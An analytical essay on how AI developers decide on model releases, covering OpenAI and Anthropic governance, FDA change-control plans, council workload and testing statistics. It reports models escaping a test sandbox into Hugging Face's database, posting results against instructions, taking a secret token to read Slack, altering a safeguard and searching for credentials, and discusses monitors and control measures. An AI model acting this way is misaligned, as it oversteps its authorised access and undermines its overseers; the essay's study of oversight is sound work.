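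On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released one such file "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Ten days later about 99% of the sensors were back online.

The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a template for detecting a new type of attack. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the tests and early files used a wildcard for the last field, which accepted any value, so the sensor never had to read it. One of two additions to the July file required a specific value in field 21. An automated check called the Content Validator passed the file because it was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values.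 When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had relied on earlier approvals. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's explanation that it deployed the file based on the template's tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the success of several earlier files. None of those files had used the field that failed.

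The company also released the update without a staged rollout, which might have contained the fault. It concluded in its report that content of this type should be released in stages, and it has since added them. If the first stage had reached 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million, enough to make the fault obvious.

A human approver would probably not have caught the fault. They would have had to know that the code supplied one fewer value than the definition specified, which CrowdStrike's own engineers had missed for five months. Running the file on a few real machines would have exposed the fault quickly. CrowdStrike needed to treat the file as a release and test it accordingly, which it could have done without a council.

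### Harm before any release decision

In July 2026, OpenAI models harmed another company during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. While taking a cybersecurity test, the models broke out of OpenAI's isolated environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that they were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, and a more capable unreleased model. The day before OpenAI announced this, it disclosed that another unreleased model had publicly posted its benchmark results despite instructions to keep them private.

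Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like an aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Requiring approval before public release does not protect people harmed during testing.

OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model during the test. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Any scheme that sorts models by ability has this weakness, because the developer has to estimate a model's abilities before it has finished measuring them. A cautious developer would give an untested model the controls meant for the highest level of ability it could plausibly have, and relax them as results come in.

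OpenAI's written policy had also put most of its requirements later in the process. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. Models at the lower level, High, need sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only models at the upper level, Critical, need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

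After the incident, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and it assessed jobs individually before letting them resume, Help Net Security reported. Approving individual jobs is better than approving models, because the same model can be harmless in a closed test and dangerous with an internet connection. OpenAI also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol.

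If a policy requires approval only for public release, nobody has to approve a model that is used only inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), summarising an investigation by the news site Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think some of their new models may never reach the public. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Anthropic told Axios that this would not remove the risk.

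### Reviews between research, internal use and public use

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how it now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each of the last two. The protections differ by stage because the model's access differs. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises the part on internal use.

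| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with no live internet access, for frontier training | Isolation and monitoring, because OpenAI is less sure of the model's alignment |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, if employees allow it | Alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring |
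| External deployment | Whatever users and customers connect it to | Alignment and limits built into the surrounding system |

The review before internal deployment may be more important than the review before public launch. Internal deployment takes the model out of an environment built to contain it and gives it access to its developer's code and messages. A developer that saved its most careful review for the public launch would already have been exposed to the model for weeks or months.

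Neither review would have prevented the Hugging Face incident or the one on 20 September 2026, when a model in training gained limited internet access and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Both incidents happened during research, before the review that ends that stage. OpenAI therefore now requires an approved safety case, a structured written argument that the work is safe enough, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this rule as part of Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, its initial guidelines for safety cases in training cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

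OpenAI's description leaves some room for discretion. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, and it wrote in its May 2026 governance framework that risk assessment "may" take place during development and after deployment. On 16 November OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine OpenAI's claim that its models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use.

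Anthropic's rules for internal models are mostly about reporting. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. The report covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold.

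If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model is significantly riskier. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic can meet both duties after the model is in use. The policy also sets no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days.

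Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff, approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions and decides with the chief executive whether each risk assessment is adequate. But the policy doesn't list which internal deployments are relevant, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular one needed approval. The policy also covers only catastrophic risks. The 100-word limit in Claude Code's prompt was well outside that scope, so a developer needs a separate rule for ordinary product changes.

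### Approving a kind of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device normally has to apply to the agency again, which is slow for software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* as part of its decision on a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

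The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled software asks for three things in a plan:

- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol for making them, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and in combination.

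For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of one lung disease in X-rays might allow retraining on images from another make of scanner. On a separate test set, the new version would have to find at least as many true cases as the old one and raise no more false alarms. The manufacturer runs these tests for every new version and keeps the results. If a version fails, it can't be released under the plan.

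Other changes fall outside the plan. Making the software look for a second disease would change what the device is for, so the manufacturer would need a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. If the plan doesn't mention a modification, the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer must apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The law also limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. A manufacturer claiming equivalence must compare its device with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan. AI developers could adopt a similar rule by comparing each candidate with the last version that people approved, as well as the version now in use.

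A plan of this kind would suit a good deal of the routine work on a general-purpose model. A council might approve the following rule for a programming assistant's system prompt:

```
allowed:       edits to tone, length and formatting
not allowed:   edits that mention tools, permissions or safety rules
test:          the full evaluation set, run on the complete prompt
pass mark:     no score more than 1 point below the last version
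               that the council approved
rollout:       1% of users for two days, then everyone
if it fails:   restore the previous prompt and tell the council
```

Anthropic's 100-word limit would have been an allowed edit under this rule. Given the 3% drop that Anthropic found later, it would then have failed the test without any council member having to read it.

A plan would not suit a new frontier model. The FDA's approach depends on a device having a defined use, so that the manufacturer knows what to test and the agency knows what counts as a change of purpose. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined use. If further training makes it better at finding security flaws in software, it may become much more dangerous even though its stated purpose hasn't changed. Nobody can set a sensible pass mark for an unexpected ability. A plan could still require human review of any candidate that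 shows an unexpected gain on a test of dangerous abilities, which would at least catch gains in the abilities that the developer tests for.

Further training of a widely used chatbot falls somewhere in between. The GPT-4o update could have met a plan based on the tests OpenAI had at the time. Until a developer can measure a model's manner well, it should probably keep people involved in deciding whether to release these updates.

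A medical manufacturer also needs a regulator to approve its plan, while an AI developer may be able to approve the plan for its own models. CrowdStrike shows what can go wrong even when a company means well. Its template worked much like a plan. The company tested the template once, then released files that used it after an automated check. The check shared a mistaken assumption with the template, so it gave no independent protection. Even under a plan, developers should therefore run every change on the real system and release it in stages.

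### How many candidates a council can examine

A release council has a fixed number of hours. If it sits for 12 hours a week, it can spend 3 hours on each of 4 candidates, but only 1 hour on each of 12.

The loss is worse than it looks, because the council spends part of each review learning what the candidate is. If it needs 45 minutes to understand what has changed and which tests the developer ran, it has only the remaining time to find anything the developer doesn't already know.

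| Candidates a week | Time for each | Left for examining each | Total examination a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 h | 2 h 15 min | 9 h |
| 8 | 1 h 30 min | 45 min | 6 h |
| 12 | 1 h | 15 min | 3 h |
| 16 | 45 min | none | none |

When the number of candidates triples, the total amount of examination the council does falls to a third, and the amount each candidate gets falls to a ninth. At 16 candidates a week, the council does no examination at all, even though it works as hard as before.

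The council could instead require 3 hours for each candidate and let the rest wait. With 12 arriving and 4 leaving each week, the queue grows by 8. After ten weeks it holds 80 candidates, and a new arrival waits 20 weeks. Few companies would tolerate that for long, so the council would probably come under pressure to hurry.

Sorting relieves the problem if it removes enough candidates. Suppose that 3 of the 12 are serious candidates, meaning new models, new permissions or loosened safeguards, and that the other 9 fall under plans the council has already approved. The council can spend 3 hours on each serious candidate and its last 3 hours on one of the others, chosen at random. Each routine change then has a one in nine chance of a full review, which gives engineers a reason to classify their changes honestly and helps the council find plans that are too loose. The arrangement breaks down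 in a week with 4 serious candidates, because reviewing them takes all 12 hours.

Frontier developers may be close to that point. According to Exame, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, and a version of Sol for everyday conversation on November 23. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than two months before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Even at 3 hours each, which is very little for a flagship model, the three releases would take up 9 of the council's 12 hours. That would leave 3 hours for every internal model, new tool and prompt edit.

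AI systems now do much of the work that produces these changes. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures the number of release candidates, which has surely not risen that much. But even a tripling would cut the council's time for each candidate from 3 hours to 1.

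The growth will probably come first in smaller changes. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a company can make only a few, however fast its software writes code. But prompts, tool connections and routing rules are mostly text and code, so coding agents can produce them in almost any quantity. The workload will therefore depend heavily on how well a developer sorts these changes and whether it has approved plans for the harmless ones in advance.

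More reviewers would help, but experts who can judge a frontier model are scarce. Using AI reviewers for the serious candidates would bring back the problem of shared errors and give existing models influence over which successors people approve. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported OpenAI's warning that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI does more of the research. Permission to carry out research without supervision is therefore among the most consequential that a developer can give a model. Like other new tools and permissions, it should require human approval, even if the model has been in internal use for months.

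## Who may approve, refuse or delay a release

Once a developer knows which changes need human approval, it has to decide who can approve them and who can overrule that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on this, but they cover only severe risks, not ordinary product changes like the GPT-4o update.

| Developer | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Who can delay or reverse | Who only learns of it | What it publishes |
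|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff write reports on abilities and safeguards; the Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation | The company's leadership | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Employees, who can ask for a summary | For major releases, the tests, the results and the reasons for the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts draft a Risk Report; other staff criticise it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on comparison with other developers | The board and the trust in all other cases; at least 200 employees | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions |

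### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff run automated tests on a candidate model and send the results to the internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper research, such as testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

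The group makes the final decision only on whether the framework applies to a model in an ambiguous case. Anything else it sends to the company's leadership is advice, so the leadership could release a model even if every member of the group opposed it.

As a check on the leadership, the first version of the framework gave the board of directors a veto over these decisions in 2023, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The board later set up the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

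OpenAI strengthened that power in October 2025, when it restructured its business and made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who could attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

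A committee can halt only the releases it hears about in time. If it is briefed only on "major" models, someone in the company has to decide which models are major. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the committee "may" oversee the decisions that move a model from research to internal use and then to the public. If "may" means the oversight is optional, a model could move into internal use without the committee knowing.

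OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten *Preparedness Framework* by the end of November 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public one. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Help Net Security reports that on 7 August 2026, with the rewrite unfinished, the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI was also still working on a framework for its safety cases at the end of September, according to The Indian Express.

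### Anthropic's two deciders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then approve the risk assessment and the development or deployment plans that depend on it. Afterwards they "promptly" share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

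The board and the trust must both approve the report if *marginal risk* plays a major role in the decision to release a model. A developer making a marginal-risk argument accepts that its model is dangerous but claims that it adds little to the danger from other developers' models. Such arguments deserve a second opinion because every developer can make them at once. If five companies each cite the other four's models, all five can release models they would not have defended without that comparison.

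The safeguard depends on whether the comparison plays a "major" role, and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on interpretation. The officer is one of the two people who would lose the final say, and can therefore decide whether they lose it. Anthropic could remove this conflict by letting the trust judge whether the role is "major".

The other weak point is timing, because the board and the trust approve Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't write one for each new model. Suppose it publishes reports in March and September and releases a much more capable model in June. It must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. Anthropic could release the June model on a marginal-risk argument, and the policy would not clearly require anyone beyond the two usual decision-makers to approve the release.

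OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. The framework's section on marginal risk doesn't require anyone else's approval. While Anthropic relies on a second signature, OpenAI relies on publicity, which can embarrass a company, but probably only after it has made the decision.

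The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss him. This process could work against a long pattern of bad decisions, but it is unlikely to stop a launch that is only days away.

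The trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, a power Anthropic added in April 2026, and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the two deciders have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and trust consider a report, and may require this later.

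Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, though the policy doesn't require such a review for every model. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model may find real errors in an argument about its own safety, but nobody should count its agreement as independent approval.

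Anthropic has given itself more freedom to proceed with releases. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet argue strongly that the risk is contained, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. The current policy allows such a pause but may not have required it. If it didn't, the company's leadership could end the pause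 at its own discretion.

The rules can change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the chief executive can't quietly change a rule just before a launch. For that reason, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* goes a little too far in arguing that outsiders have to trust Anthropic because it can rewrite the text at any time. But the board only has to consult the trust, so even if the trust objected, the directors could remove its right to approve marginal-risk cases.

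### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers described their arrangements more briefly, in frameworks published in 2025 that they may have revised since. Microsoft gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Google DeepMind left it to an "appropriate" governance body, which had to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached a critical level of ability could be made generally available. At Meta, senior decision-makers reviewed the risk assessment. xAI planned to appoint an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks, but named no person or body to weigh the risks together and approve a release.

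If a rule lets an "appropriate" council or its "delegate" decide on a release, a company can comply by sending a difficult model to the council most likely to approve it, or by delegating the decision to the head of the product. A stricter rule would name the office that decides on each kind of candidate and bar anyone responsible for the launch date from acting as its delegate.

### One person or a committee

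A single decider can act within an hour, and everybody knows whom to ask afterwards. But one person has only their own expertise and works for one employer, which may want the model released. The members of a committee know more between them, but each can assume that someone else checked the difficult part.

The two forms combine well if the committee examines the candidate and one person decides. OpenAI's structure is close to this, and the company keeps a record of the advisory group's recommendations and reasoning. The record is most useful if it also includes the minority's view. A group that must agree on one recommendation will tend to drop a doubt that only one member has, and a doubt about a new kind of fault is likely to start with one person.

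At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, but the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive prevails. The policy's governance section also leaves out who appoints and dismisses the officer. This may matter more than the formal powers, because the officer's veto is weak if the chief executive can replace them.

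The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves deployments under it, interprets it, and receives reports that someone has broken it. To limit the conflict of interest in the last role, Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer's own conduct. Nobody provides a similar check when the officer interprets an ambiguous rule in favour of release.

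### Insiders and outsiders

Insiders understand the model, can question the engineers quickly and notice when a report leaves something out. They also have more to lose from a delay than outsiders do. Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An employee who holds shares and refuses to release a flagship model may reduce their own wealth and their colleagues'.

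Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that a July 2026 reorganisation put OpenAI's safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety engineers a say in design and launch decisions much earlier. That helps because faults are easier to fix before training ends. But the people who gather evidence against a release now answer to someone who is also responsible for research, so the independent part of the review has to come from elsewhere.

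Outsiders can refuse a release more easily, but they have less time and often less technical knowledge. The members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October 2026, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. These people are well qualified to judge whether an argument is coherent, but they are less likely to know that a test was too easy or that the engineers left out the one experiment that would have raised concerns.

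Outsiders therefore need their own experts and the right to see evidence that the developer didn't select. Anthropic sets useful conditions for its external reviewers. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. Their organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Once under contract, reviewers may publish criticism as long as they keep confidential details secret. These conditions would also suit advisers to a board committee, provided the advisers could report before the release.

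### Unanimity, a majority or a single veto

Requiring every member of a council to approve a candidate is the same as giving each of them a veto. The choice of voting rule changes the results a great deal, even with the same reviewers. Take the earlier example of 100 candidates a year, 2 of them faulty, and suppose that three reviewers each catch 30% of the faulty ones and wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones. If they judge independently:

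| Objections needed to refuse | Faulty candidates stopped a year | Sound candidates held a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1.3 | 14 |
| Two of three | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Compared with majority voting, the single veto stops about 0.9 more faulty candidates and delays about 13 more sound ones. It is worth having if releasing a faulty candidate does more harm than delaying about 15 sound ones, as it probably would for a model with dangerous new abilities. Real reviewers read the same reports and talk to each other, so their errors overlap and the three rules differ less in practice than in the table.

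Majority voting has another weakness when members have different expertise. If the only biologist on a council thinks that a model gives dangerous help with viruses, two colleagues who know nothing about viruses can outvote her without any evidence of their own. A developer can avoid this by giving each specialist a veto within their own field and leaving the overall judgment of risks and benefits to a vote or to one person.

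A specialist who can refuse a release alone should have to give a written reason and state what evidence would change their mind. Otherwise the engineers won't know what to fix, and the veto may never end.

### What happens if nobody answers

The more people who must approve a release, the more often at least one of them will be unavailable. If a release needs five signatures and each signatory is unavailable one day in ten, independently of the others, all five signatures can be obtained on only 59% of days (0.9 to the power of 5). If each signatory has a deputy who is also unavailable one day in ten, again independently, the figure rises to 95%.

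If the people who decide or advise on a release have no deputies, a company will come under pressure to treat their silence as consent. That is dangerous if the silent person makes the decision, but reasonable if they only advise. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group could not block a decision by failing to respond. The leadership still had to decide, so a model could not be released just because the group missed a meeting.

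OpenAI uses the opposite default for suspicious activity by a running model. When a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Pausing for a false alarm wastes some computing time, while ignoring a real one could lead to another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Release decisions should also default to the outcome that the company can more easily undo when nobody responds.

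For urgent repairs, the developer can authorize an on-call person to tighten a filter or withdraw a feature immediately, with a full review the next day. That person should not be able to release a new model this way, however urgent someone says it is.

A short written rule can cover most of these cases. For a new general-purpose model it might read:

```
decides:       the chief safety officer; deputy: the head of security
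can refuse:    each specialist, within their own field, in writing
can halt:      the board's safety committee
notice:        the committee receives the full file, including dissents,
               5 working days before release
no answer:     the deputy decides after 2 working days;
               if the deputy is silent too, the current model stays
conflict:      nobody with a bonus tied to the launch may decide
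dismissal:     only the board can remove the safety officer
```

The notice period helps the board committee more than broader powers would. If the committee learns of a release after the announcement, it can only ask for a withdrawal, which is much harder to demand than a delay.

### Why a body may have a veto but no override

OpenAI's 2025 commitments let the board committee halt a release that the company's thresholds would permit, but don't let it order the release of a model that the company wants to hold back. Similarly, in Anthropic's marginal-risk cases, the trust can withhold approval but can't start a release itself.

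An outside body needs to know less to refuse a release than to order one against the advice of the developer's own staff. It has grounds to refuse if the developer's argument is unconvincing or a piece of evidence is missing, but to order a release it would need to know that the model was safe, which takes far more work and closer access than a few board members have.

If a committee could release a model that the safety staff had refused, any product manager with a delayed launch would also have a reason to appeal to it. A committee that can only refuse releases gives them no such reason, and adding one can't create a new way to bypass the safety staff.

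Each body that has a veto adds to a bias towards delay. This bias is easy to overlook because useful models that are never released don't make the news, as harmful releases do. One remedy is to let each veto expire after, say, 30 days unless the body renews it with reasons. Whoever ordinarily decides on releases would still have to approve the model's release after a veto expired.

Someone must still be able to accept a known risk, because no frontier model passes every possible test. At OpenAI, the leadership can do this by rejecting the advisory group's recommendation. The board committee should see such decisions, along with the group's objections, before the release. These decisions deserve more of its time than launches everyone supports, because the advisers who are closest to the evidence disagree with the leaders who are closest to the revenue.

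### What the law adds

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to have a decision process, describe it and follow it. They don't generally require a public official to approve a release in advance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, covers a company's internal arrangements in the most detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for managing those risks, overseeing the managers and checking that the process works. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model.

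OpenAI has a second board involved in the process. It wrote in its governance framework of May 2026 that the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but it did not say whether they could stop a European release that the American leadership had approved. The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Any release authority could record those conditions, so that people know in advance what should make them reconsider.

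California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes the release procedure legally binding, though the company largely designs it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar.

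This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a legal compliance framework separate from their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI says its framework meets the baseline legal requirements and its policy may go further. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Separate documents can be sensible, since the laws and the companies define catastrophic risk differently. But readers have to check which document contains a veto to know whether it has legal force.

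The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A committee's ability to affect a release will depend on the powers and advance notice that the company chooses to give it.

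## What a release council can check

A release council has a few hours, a file of test results and the right to ask questions. With these, it can determine some things conclusively, such as whether the required tests ran on the version about to be released, and estimate others by sampling. It can't establish that the model has no unknown faults, no matter how long it meets.

### What the records can settle

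The easiest checks are on how the evidence was produced. They require no knowledge of biology or cybersecurity, and a council member can finish most of them in an hour if the developer keeps good records.

| Question | What to look at | Reason to hold the release |
|---|---|---|
| Did every required test run on the exact version to be shipped? | The identifiers of the model, prompt, tools and filters in each test log | Somebody changed one of them after the test |
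| Did a threshold move after the results came in? | The dated history of each threshold | A threshold became easier, and only the launch team agreed to it |
| Which failures did somebody waive? | All failed and discarded runs, with names and reasons | A waiver has no name, reason or end date |
| Who disagreed? | Objections in the objectors' own words | The file has only the launch team's summary of them |
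| Is there a plan for stopping the model? | The person on call, the steps, and the date of the last rehearsal | Nobody has tried the steps with this version |

The tested version of a model can easily differ from the released one because testing and training overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, says that the evaluation company Apollo Research examined a "near-final, representative version". That is probably enough to find general tendencies, but a council would still need to ask what changed afterwards and who decided the change was harmless.

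A pass mark can also change without anyone editing it. If a candidate model must do at least as well as its predecessor, the mark depends on which version of the predecessor the engineers tested. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch.

Even careful records contain mistakes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it expanded the model's card to say more about what its alignment tests could not show, and on 22 September it corrected the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone who relied on the original card had a faulty medical score, though neither change means that the release was wrong. A council can guard against such errors by choosing one important test without notice and having someone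 outside the original team rerun it.

The council also needs to know that nobody has edited the transcripts. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safer training recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage. This storage would also work for a release review.

### Reading transcripts and questioning evaluators

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's programming assistant. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as severe, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks.

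A council could read all 34 cases in under six hours, at ten minutes each, and would learn details that the total leaves out. In one case, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked the model to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code, and the model altered a safeguard that blocked this. Taking and using the token was plainly outside the first user's request, but people could disagree about whether the second user had authorised the change to the safeguard.

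The council should also ask for a breakdown of flags by type. Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords and keys. That difference matters if the model will soon have access to systems that hold many credentials.

Flagged transcripts show only what the monitor detected, so the council should read some unflagged ones too. Reading 100 at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, and if the council finds nothing wrong, it can conclude only that the monitor probably misses severe behaviour in fewer than 3% of unflagged transcripts. Reading is more useful for noticing a kind of fault that nobody has defined, as the testers of the GPT-4o update partly did.

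A release council can settle some doubts by talking briefly with an evaluator. For example, OpenAI wrote on Astra's launch page that, in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort in what appears to be the same test. The two figures may come from different settings, and the evaluator would know whether they do. The council can also ask the evaluator which result was most surprising and which test the team had no time to run. People answer that last question more freely when the head of the launch is not in the room.

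Finally, the council can ask for another test. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra looked for a way around barriers such as an access-denied message in 19% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished, so the training could not have targeted it, but most of the situations were low-stakes and the usual safeguards were off. A council could request the same test with serious stakes and the safeguards on. It should write down beforehand which result would change its decision, since otherwise the test will only delay that decision.

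### What no failures in 3,000 tests can show

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^3000 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%
```

A council can get nearly the same answer in a meeting by dividing 3 by the number of tests. A model that fails in one conversation out of 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests one time in twenty. If users had a million conversations with it each day, it would fail in 1,000 of them.

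| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows, at a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

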